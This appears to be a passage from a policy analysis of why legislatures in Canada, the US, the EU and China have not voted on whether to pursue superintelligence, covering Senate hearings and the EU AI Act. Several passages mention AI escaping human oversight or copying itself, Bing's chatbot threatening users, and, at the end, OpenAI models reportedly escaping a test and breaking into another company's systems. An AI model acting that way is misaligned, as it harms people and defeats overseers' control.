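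Canadian legislators have heard the case for stopping the pursuit of transformative AI but do not appear to have voted on it. In November 2025 Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, warned a House of Commons committee about AI that surpasses the smartest humans at every mental task. Another witness, in evidence published by the Government of Canada, called for a national debate with public hearings across the country. In March 2026 the Senate adopted LaBoucane-Benson's (2026) *Motion to Resolve into Committee of the Whole to Consider Artificial Intelligence*, a procedural motion that allowed senators to question the minister responsible for AI for up to 75 minutes.

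Some Canadian members of both houses have gone further outside the chamber by signing ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls on Canada to negotiate an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group, had also supported Lord Hunt with his debate in London. By its definition, superintelligent AI can autonomously compromise national security and escape human oversight, whereas Bourgon's definition is about mental ability. A legislature would have to choose between such definitions before it could vote on a ban.

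In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament noted in the preamble that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. It recommended measures on liability, ethics and a register of advanced robots, but made no recommendation on whether anyone should build such AI.

The American state resolutions on AI policy that have attracted attention are mostly about who may regulate AI. The Ohio House's *House Concurrent Resolution 31*, for example, would urge Congress to reject any moratorium on state AI laws, but it was still in committee. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a moratorium from a budget bill. Both measures concerned which legislatures could act, rather than what they should do.

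China's position is harder to compare. Its national legislature, the National People's Congress, approved a five-year plan in March 2021 that listed AI first among frontier technologies. In October 2025 the congress's standing committee added an article to the Cybersecurity Law that supports AI research and calls for ethical rules and better monitoring of risks. Together, these votes promote AI with some safeguards. But the Communist Party and the government set the direction beforehand, and the full congress has never voted down a bill they put to it. The first of the five tests, whether anyone demanded a decision, is also much harder to apply where people cannot freely organize to make demands.

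As of 6 December 2026, no national legislature appears to have held a recorded vote on whether anyone should build transformative AI or superintelligence, and no national, state or devolved legislature appears to have adopted a motion answering that question. American state legislatures pass thousands of resolutions a year, so a minor exception could have escaped notice. The question had reached legislatures by then. Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that bills to ban superintelligence had appeared in Washington and London, though neither had become law.

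### Three technologies that Congress did vote on

Congress has voted on whether to pursue other technologies. The cases below cover votes on whether to build a supersonic airliner, whether to finish the world's largest particle accelerator, and whether to allow human cloning.

| Date | Chamber | What members voted on | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 1971 | House | Removing money for the supersonic airliner | 215–204 | Money removed |
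| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restoring that money | 46–51 | Not restored |
| 24 June 1993 | House | Ending the Superconducting Super Collider | 280–150 | House against the project |
| 30 September 1993 | Senate | Keeping the collider | 57–42 | Senate for the project |
| 19 October 1993 | House | Insisting on ending the collider | 282–143 | Senate gave way |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Banning cloned births but allowing cloning for research | 178–249 | Rejected |
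| 31 July 2001 | House | Banning all human cloning | 265–162 | Passed the House only |

Boeing was developing the supersonic airliner, but the government was paying most of the costs. Supporters wanted to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde, while opponents objected to the expense, the sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere. A change in House rules probably mattered too. Until 1971, members usually voted on amendments like the one on the airliner without a record of their names. A reform passed in 1970 allowed recorded votes, and the airliner was one of the first big issues on which voters could find out how their representative had voted.

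The collider was to be an underground ring in Texas, 54 miles around. Its estimated cost had risen from about $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, and the builders had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel. The House had voted to end the project in 1992 as well, but the Senate voted to keep funding it. Because the project needed new funding every year, its opponents could try again the next year.

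Neither of these votes prohibited anything. Boeing could have continued at its own expense, and physicists in Geneva went on to build a smaller collider. But nobody in the United States was willing to replace the government's money, so withholding it was enough to stop both projects there.

### Whether private funding explains the missing vote

Members of Congress had to take a position on the airliner and the collider because both projects depended on federal money. Spending that money required a law, and a member who wanted to stop either project could propose cutting its funding. If Congress had done nothing, the money would have run out. Private investors fund frontier AI, however, so the work continues if Congress does nothing. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI. Cutting all the money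 in the 2020 act would not have stopped any of these companies.

This is a good explanation of why nothing has forced a vote on whether to pursue transformative AI, and it doesn't assume that anyone suppressed the issue. It would also explain why the votes that did take place were so often about research funding or the government's own use of AI, where Congress has to act.

Cloning shows the limits of the explanation. The government was not funding human cloning in 2001, and no budget deadline forced the House to vote on it. Interest had grown since 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. By 2001 two fertility doctors and a company linked to a religious sect were saying publicly that they intended to clone people. Within months the House voted for a ban, aimed mainly at private efforts, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. The Republican leaders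 of the House and President George W. Bush had wanted a vote.

On 15 November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that embryos made by cloning fell outside the existing law on embryo research. The British government introduced a bill to ban placing such embryos in a woman, and Parliament had passed it into law by 4 December. Legislatures can evidently decide within three weeks whether a privately funded technology should go ahead, if those who control the timetable want a decision.

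Public funding forces legislators to decide on a program only when they know what they are funding and can remove that item from the rest of the budget. During the Second World War, Congress paid about $2 billion for the atomic bomb, but the War Department hid the money in larger budgets and told only a few congressional leaders what it was for. In China, the state supports AI heavily, but the National People's Congress votes on the budget as a whole.

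Private funding, then, makes it easy to avoid a vote, but explaining why legislators avoided one requires looking at other differences between AI and cloning. One difference is that hardly any business depended on producing cloned babies. Biotechnology companies did care about cloning embryos for research, and that issue stalled the American ban. Senators broadly agreed on banning cloned births but not on research, and the Senate never passed the House bill. Companies had far more at stake in frontier AI by the time legislators proposed to ban superintelligence. This fits Crenson's point about pollution control, that a few companies bear the cost and have good reason to resist.

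Cloning was also easier to define than superintelligence. The House bill described a laboratory procedure, the transfer of genetic material from a body cell into an egg without a nucleus, and a prosecutor could establish whether that had happened. Nobody has an equally simple test for superintelligence, and developers might discover only after training the first such system that it met a definition based on ability. Legislators may therefore have held back because they had no workable text to vote on. That would be Kingdon's explanation, and it would apply even if no gatekeeper had blocked a vote. The comparison with cloning cannot separate the two explanations, since AI differed from cloning in both respects.

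### Whether private research needs a vote

Some people think the absence of a vote is wrong, whatever caused it. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue that the public should decide whether it wants AGI before anyone decides how to build it safely. The essay's cover is dated March 2023, though the text looks back on the whole of that year.

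Lazar and Pascal start from the idea that people in a democracy govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. They argue that AGI could change everyone's life more than any earlier invention, and that whether it arrives is a choice. A few people at a few companies are making that choice for everybody, which they call "self-evidently undemocratic." In their view, company boards cannot fix this, however public-spirited they are, because they do not represent the people affected. Nor can safety rules, because debating guardrails presupposes that the public has already agreed to the project.

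They anticipate the reply that AI companies already consult the public. They point out that a company that invites suggestions still controls the agenda and decides where suggestions are welcome. The quarry company's liaison panel worked in much the same way.

Lazar and Pascal also argue that AGI could end democracy even if it did everything people asked. If it were better than most humans at all intellectual work, it would also be better at governing. People would first let it carry out decisions, then let it choose which tasks mattered, and eventually let it set the priorities. Human supervision would not help much, because people who rely on an automated system tend to be bad at stepping in when it fails. Once AGI was setting priorities, it might be too late for legislatures to vote on whether to pursue it.

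The second argument is stronger. If every invention that changed everyone's life needed public approval first, legislatures would have had to vote on the smartphone, and few people think they should have. There is a better case for requiring approval of an invention that might take over the work of government. The argument's strength depends on a prediction about how much authority people would hand over. Lazar and Pascal also leave open how the public would decide, and what should happen if one country approved and its neighbours did not.

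Some writers offer human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because Congress never finished passing a ban. Scientists' own reluctance, pressure from regulators and a patchwork of state laws did much to hold cloning back in the United States.

The opposing view is that lawful private research needs no one's approval in advance. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, defended it in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. The Clinton administration had taken a similar approach to online commerce in 1997, when it said the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

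There are good reasons for this default. In a free society people may do what the law does not forbid, and those who want to forbid something have to persuade a majority. Legislators are also poor judges of inventions that do not exist yet. If Congress had voted in 1990 on whether to allow the World Wide Web, members would have known almost nothing about its benefits or harms. Requiring permission first also favours established companies, which can afford to wait and may lobby to keep newcomers out.

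The two sides disagree most about whether people could correct a mistake afterwards. Thierer's default works well for products whose faults show up early and whose makers can withdraw them, but badly if the first serious failure is irreversible, and he allowed for more precaution in such cases. Someone who accepts his principle could therefore still want a vote on superintelligence, if persuaded that the danger is real and that nobody could undo the damage. Those who think the danger is remote would see no more need for a vote now than in 1990.

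They also disagree about what it means when a legislature does nothing. Thierer holds that Congress can ban AI research whenever it likes, so its inaction amounts to permission. Lazar and Pascal see it as a choice that the public is "already making passively, by default." Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic against the AI companies, predicts that the public would probably end the effort if it had a vote. Its evidence includes a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. But worry about AI in daily life is weak evidence that people want to stop research.

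Thierer's principle explains the missing vote well as long as no legislator has asked for one, because private research can go ahead without a vote. A bill to ban that research needs a vote to pass. Once members had introduced such bills, the absence of a vote needed another explanation, such as a lack of support or someone's control over the timetable.

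## The US Senate's hearings and closed forums of 2023 and 2024

American senators had an unusually good chance to consider whether to pursue transformative AI in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT had recently made AI a popular subject, both parties were interested, and the heads of the leading companies came to Washington to answer questions. One subcommittee held six public hearings, and another group of senators ran nine closed forums and published a plan for legislation. The senators heard warnings of human extinction, but nearly all the remedies they discussed were safeguards for a technology they expected companies to keep building.

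Technical framing, which treats an issue as one for experts to manage, could explain this. But the senators may also have considered stopping and rejected it for their own reasons, in which case nobody kept the question from them.

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They heard 21 witnesses.

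| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislating on AI | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
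| 10 January 2024 | The future of journalism | Three media executives and a journalism professor |
| 16 April 2024 | Election deepfakes | Heads of three AI companies and New Hampshire's secretary of state |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) |

According to the official record of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He said the aim of the series was "to write the rules of AI." Hawley asked whether AI would spread knowledge and liberty as the printing press had or haunt the world like the atom bomb. He thought the answer was partly up to Congress and the American people.

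Blumenthal later quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, called job losses his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman and Montgomery both talked about jobs. Marcus, a psychologist and a critic of the AI companies, then said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. When Blumenthal let him answer again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world."

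For a few minutes, a question about extinction became one about employment, a more familiar subject for Congress. Job losses were a more immediate concern and Blumenthal may have misread the line, so the shift did not require anyone to be hiding anything. The original question returned only when a witness from outside the large companies raised it again.

The remedies at that hearing ranged from mild to fairly strict. Blumenthal proposed independent tests, labels like those on food, and bans on some uses of AI. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Altman suggested that the government might license models above a certain capability level. Senators from both parties also discussed a national AI regulator, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), and Altman supported the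 idea.

Licensing comes closer than labels to the question of whether to proceed, because an agency can refuse a licence. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body in a framework they published in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. Even such a law would not have required Congress to decide whether it wanted superintelligence, because any company that passed the agency's tests could have gone ahead. The companies' support for licensing did not last. In May 2025, Altman and other executives urged a different Senate committee to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*.

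The hearing of July 2023 dealt most directly with extinction. Russell asked the senators how people could keep power forever over "entities that will eventually become more powerful than us," according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation* (2023). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the senators and witnesses for a substantive discussion of existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). This is strong evidence that senators had heard about the danger.

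The senators also knew of the idea of stopping, at least temporarily. Russell and Bengio had signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Blumenthal brought up the pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

The remark fits badly with the theory of nondecisions. The chair knew of the demand, described it in public and gave a reason for setting it aside, which Bachrach and Baratz would at first have called a decision not to act. But he was one senator making a prediction, and nobody gave his colleagues a proposal to accept or reject.

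### The closed forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties organized the AI Insight Forums. They explained in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) that they wanted to supplement the committees' work because AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. They arranged three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 and nine forums that autumn, with more than 150 experts. The organizers kept the public out but later published the participants' names and links to their written statements.

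At the first forum, 15 of the 31 listed participants worked for technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three union leaders and several civil rights advocates also attended. Schumer told reporters that everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. People who wanted a ban on superintelligence and people who wanted one light federal rule could both say yes to that question. Hawley stayed away and objected to consulting the largest companies behind closed doors.

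The forums also included critics of the companies' plans. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organized the letter asking for a pause, attended the second forum, on how to support American innovation in AI, as did the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Malo Bourgon, who would later warn Canadian legislators about superintelligence, took part in the eighth, on risk. But the organizers had chosen the subjects, and it is hard for a guest at a meeting about how to support innovation to raise the question of whether to support it.

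The group published its roadmap in May 2024. Its most definite recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The senators took the figure from a national commission that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired. Some of the money would have gone to testing and safety research.

On risk, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems and withhold any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and to consider rules based on what a system can do, provided the rules allowed for "continued AI innovation." The bans they raised were on uses of AI. They suggested prohibiting social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, and reviewing other uses that Congress might ban.

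The roadmap mentions "potential doomsday scenarios" in its introduction and has a paragraph on AGI in the chapter on national security. In that paragraph, the senators noted that people disagreed about what AGI was. They asked committees to define it, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and develop "an appropriate policy framework."

The senators had not ruled out a ban, since a policy framework could include one, and honest uncertainty explains the AGI paragraph quite well. It explains less well why they put a figure on innovation funding first and left others to find out how dangerous the most advanced products might be, although much of the research would have had nothing to do with AGI. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap, most of them critical, though the head of IBM praised it.

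### What participants in the hearings took for granted

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six "Oversight of AI" hearings for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. She drew on Lukes's idea that power can shape what people want, and on the work of the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner described a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money. The harvester eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, but when farm workers' representatives sued, many people dismissed them as opponents of progress. Winner also argued that a society has the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before investment and habit fix the choice, so Leach studied early hearings.

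Leach worked through about 15 hours of testimony. She first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on what understandings of AI the participants had in common. She found three:

- **AI has tremendous potential benefits.** Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer and limit climate change, and said that OpenAI's systems could not do so yet. Leach thinks that senators often dropped the qualification and spoke as if the benefits were certain.
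- **AI is inevitable.** Dally said the genie was "already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach also counts Blumenthal's remark about the pause.
- **American AI serves American values.** Leach calls this AI nationalism. Senator Chris Coons, for example, worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and wanted AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets.

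Leach argues that these assumptions made strict limits on the companies seem impossible or un-American. She also points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that regulation might stall it. The witnesses could reply that American rules would slow only American companies. Leach is mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination and energy use, and she leaves open whether AGI is possible. Her findings still matter here because anyone who held all three assumptions would see little point in a vote on whether to proceed.

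Leach's conclusions are stronger than her evidence supports. She did all the coding herself, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have found the same themes. She had Lukes and Winner in mind from the start, and she gives examples of each theme without counting how often it came up or how often someone contradicted it. Marcus told the first hearing that nobody yet knew whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin on the "enormous" potential of AI, but he called the danger profound almost immediately afterward.

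Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and once counts ten of sixteen. Her own list has 21 names, and she classes eight of them simply as industry. Adding everyone with a past or partial connection to the industry brings the total to 13, but that includes Bengio, who had called for a pause, and Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and it would be odd to treat either as a spokesman for the companies.

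She also believes that senators got these ideas from industry. Her examples don't establish that, because Booker talked about the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did, and both may have been repeating a cliché. Better evidence would be a senator who changed position after hearing the companies, or a comparison with similar hearings that didn't include them. In *AI policymaking as drama*, researchers who had taken part in official consultations in two countries also describe inevitability and hype as dominant ideas. The Senate was therefore probably not unusual, though these researchers were also critics describing what they had heard.

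### Framing before ChatGPT

The emphasis on innovation predated the hearings. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key AI strategy papers. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and points of view in them. Innovation came up in 59 documents and ethics in 57, but innovation was the most frequently mentioned theme in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and competition between countries in four.

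The most common problem described in the documents was how to realize the benefits of AI. Agencies often treated ethics as a means to that end, for example by arguing that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it. Well-known warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking hardly appeared. Officials gave detailed plans for involving experts, but only 24 documents proposed any form of public engagement and only 13 mentioned public opinion.

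None of Schiff's 16 categories of solution was a limit on how capable AI should become, although a document could have proposed one without his categories showing it. He suggests that officials preferred ideas that looked technically feasible and fitted American values, and that each agency kept to its usual work. A road safety agency, for instance, will study self-driving cars and leave inequality to others. This explanation is consistent with Kingdon's theory and doesn't require anyone to have blocked other ideas. Schiff was the only coder, and because most of the documents came from the executive branch, they are indirect evidence about Congress.

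In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether members of Congress posted more about AI on Twitter in weeks when the public did. He collected nearly 4.9 million messages about AI from the public and 1,477 from members, all from 2017 to 2019, and used lists of keywords to identify how each one framed AI. The table shows the change in members' messages for a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the public's.

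| Framing of AI | Messages from the public | Change in messages from Congress | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4,895,518 | +22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation | 925,642 | +20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics | 242,804 | +13.1% | No |
| International competition | 189,640 | +3.7% | No |

Schiff concludes that the public seems to influence Congress only when it talks about AI in general or about the economic side of AI. The estimate for ethics is uncertain, however, and does not rule out an effect. Members posted only about seven messages on AI in an average week, which makes any pattern hard to detect. People who use an AI hashtag are also unlikely to be typical voters. Those people did write about innovation nearly four times as often as about ethics, which gives some support to the view that, before 2020, Congress neglected the deeper questions because few people were asking them.

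### How a choice of ends becomes a choice of safeguards

A senator who believes that AI is inevitable can fear superintelligence, as Blumenthal seems to have done, and still see no reason to vote on whether anyone should build it. Only votes on how to limit its harms would seem useful. The belief is partly self-fulfilling, because what Congress does helps determine whether companies continue. When the chair of a subcommittee predicts that a pause will not happen, he makes one a little less likely.

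Describing AI as a race implies that if the US stops, China will build superintelligence instead, which leaves no option in which nobody builds it. This may be accurate, and a senator who accepts it after thinking it over has not been manipulated. But if it is accurate, the obvious remedy is an agreement between the countries, and a legislature could vote to seek one. The senators asked for international agreements on AI in their roadmap, but said nothing about using them to stop the race.

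Treating AI as a matter for experts narrows the question differently. Experts can estimate how likely a system is to escape human control, but they have no special authority to say how much of that risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer, or who should bear it. If a legislature asks only for tests and thresholds, whoever sets the thresholds makes that judgment.

Legislators need expert advice. Few senators could have judged for themselves what GPT-4 could do, and it was researchers, including Russell and Bengio, who told the subcommittee about the danger of extinction. Without experts, the subcommittee would have been less likely to reach the question of whether to proceed.

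Research also suggests that legislators do not insist on a technical framing of AI. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which a think tank emailed state legislators about AI. Stories about its effects on people held their attention as well as expert information did. The full study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, covered more than 7,300 legislative offices, but it measured interest in an email rather than votes.

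### Whether to wait for evidence

A related dispute is about how much proof a legislature needs before it acts. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science." Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman, and several colleagues had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that year that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching policies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought estimates of the probability of an AGI disaster were meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against.

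They have a point. Anyone can describe a disaster that has never happened, and a legislature that banned everything somebody feared would ban many useful things. It might also guard against the wrong danger.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A good safety record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Some harms are easier to measure than others, so a government that acts only on measured harms will neglect the rest.

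Casper and colleagues also compare these calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns against regulation. They point out that five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group had company ties that the article did not list. Readers have a right to know about those ties, but they do not refute the argument. The comparison with tobacco is a little unfair. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, so asking for more was often a way to stall. In 2024 nobody had seen an AI catastrophe, and people could sincerely want more evidence of the risk.

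Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, such as registration of the most powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully met one goal as of February 2025, by setting up a government institute for AI safety.

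The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani's group also wanted a registry and incident reporting, but didn't say what regulators should do about either. Neither side asked for a vote on whether to pursue transformative AI. A ban on superintelligence would be about as substantive as a rule can be, and a legislature could meet all 15 goals without taking a position on such a ban.

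Casper and colleagues hope that better information will let legislators make the larger decisions later. That could work, unless the first convincing evidence is an irreversible disaster.

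## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the best claim to have voted on whether to pursue transformative AI. In March 2024 its elected Parliament approved the AI Act, which puts binding duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. The law also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a model off the market. Members could amend the text before the final vote, so they had a chance to ban some kinds of model.

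They did not forbid any. This may have been a decision to let development continue under supervision, or the Commission may have largely settled the matter three years earlier, when it chose what kind of law to propose.

### Who can propose a European law

Members of the European Parliament can't introduce bills. Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU can normally pass a law only if the Commission has proposed it. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows Parliament, by a majority of all its members, to request a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2019, shortly before she became the Commission's president, to answer such requests with legislation, but the treaty still allows the Commission to refuse.

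The Commission keeps some control after it makes a proposal. Under Article 293 TFEU, it can alter the text until the Council, which represents the national governments, has acted. The Council needs unanimity to adopt changes that the Commission opposes, except at the last stage of negotiations. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if it has good reasons.

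The Commission has used that power on AI. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI, and in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that lawmakers had called for its revival and that the Commission stood by its decision. Parliament cannot revive the directive by itself, however many members want to. This is a clear example of negative agenda control, although the Commission may have been right that the directive would have failed.

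### How general-purpose models entered the Act

In October 2020, Parliament had used its power under Article 225 to request a law setting ethical rules for developing and using AI, and had attached a draft. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cites that request. Parliament had not asked for a decision on whether anyone should build more capable AI, so the Commission was not refusing such a request.

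The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose because the same model can write a poem or assess a loan application.

National governments began to fill this gap in 2022. In December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models", its name for large models that can serve many purposes, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release.

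Negotiators for the two institutions then agreed on stricter rules for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. France, Germany and Italy objected. Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting when the three governments pressed for a change of approach, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the three governments' position a U-turn, and Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that disagreement among governments had put the law at risk.

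That November, the three governments set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish basic facts about each model, such as its capabilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, and no stricter tier of rules for the most powerful models. They insisted that the Act regulated "the application of AI and not the technology as such." On that view, whether anyone should build a technology is outside the Act's scope.

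The final deal, reached on 9 December 2023, included binding duties, two tiers of models and fines. The three governments lost on their main points, though developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The table lists the main votes. European Sources Online gives the dates of all but the first.

| Date | Body | What it voted on | For–against–abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | Parliament | Requesting a law on the ethics of AI | 559–44–88 |
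| 14 June 2023 | Parliament | Its negotiating position | 499–28–93 |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament | The final Act | 523–46–49 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council | The final Act | Adopted; ambassadors of all 27 states had endorsed it in February |

Dahl could easily have identified the winner of this conflict. Parliament wanted binding rules, three large governments resisted, and Parliament mostly won. But both sides assumed that companies would keep building more capable models.

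### Lobbying over the general-purpose chapter

Some of the best evidence of lobbying comes from companies' own documents. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous September. The company argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk, writing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Parliament's negotiating position and the final Act both put general-purpose models in a separate category, as OpenAI had wanted. But lawmakers could have reached that view on their own, since the high-risk category was for particular uses.

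Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The companies clearly had good access, but the count can't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

Observers also linked the three governments' resistance to two young developers that opposed strict rules for foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. The governments' paper was close enough to what the companies wanted to make influence likely. However, France and Germany had wanted strong technology companies of their own for years, so they may have needed little persuading.

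This lobbying concerned how strict the rules should be. The negotiators were not discussing a ban on building certain models, so the lobbying does not show that companies kept one off the agenda. The companies' reaction to much milder rules may have discouraged members from suggesting a ban, as U.S. Steel's reputation discouraged people in Gary. Showing this would require testimony from members who wanted a ban but decided not to propose one.

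### What the Act decides about the most capable models

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category depends on a model's capabilities, and the Act presumes that it includes any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The preamble mentions the risks of losing control of a model and of a model copying itself, so the legislators had clearly heard of the dangers that worry advocates of a ban.

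The Act requires developers to manage these dangers but has no provision on whether they should build models that pose them. The practices banned in Article 5 all concern selling AI systems, putting them into service or using them.

Research mostly falls outside the Act. Recital 25 excludes models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model makes a similar exception. These exceptions are meant to protect scientific freedom. Without them, a university might need to comply with the Act before starting an experiment. But they also cover much of the period in which a company would create a superintelligence.

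The exemption has limits. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Some lawyers also argue that the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, unless the sole purpose is scientific research. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, under which they should continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code comes close to addressing whether to proceed, but companies apply criteria they largely wrote themselves.

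The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require changes to a model or its removal from the market (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests to developers were made on 24 August.

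These powers could keep a superintelligent system off the European market, and losing that market might make some companies reconsider building one. But Parliament left such choices to officials, who would make them one model at a time and mostly after the developer had finished building the model. That may be too late to prevent an accident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems.

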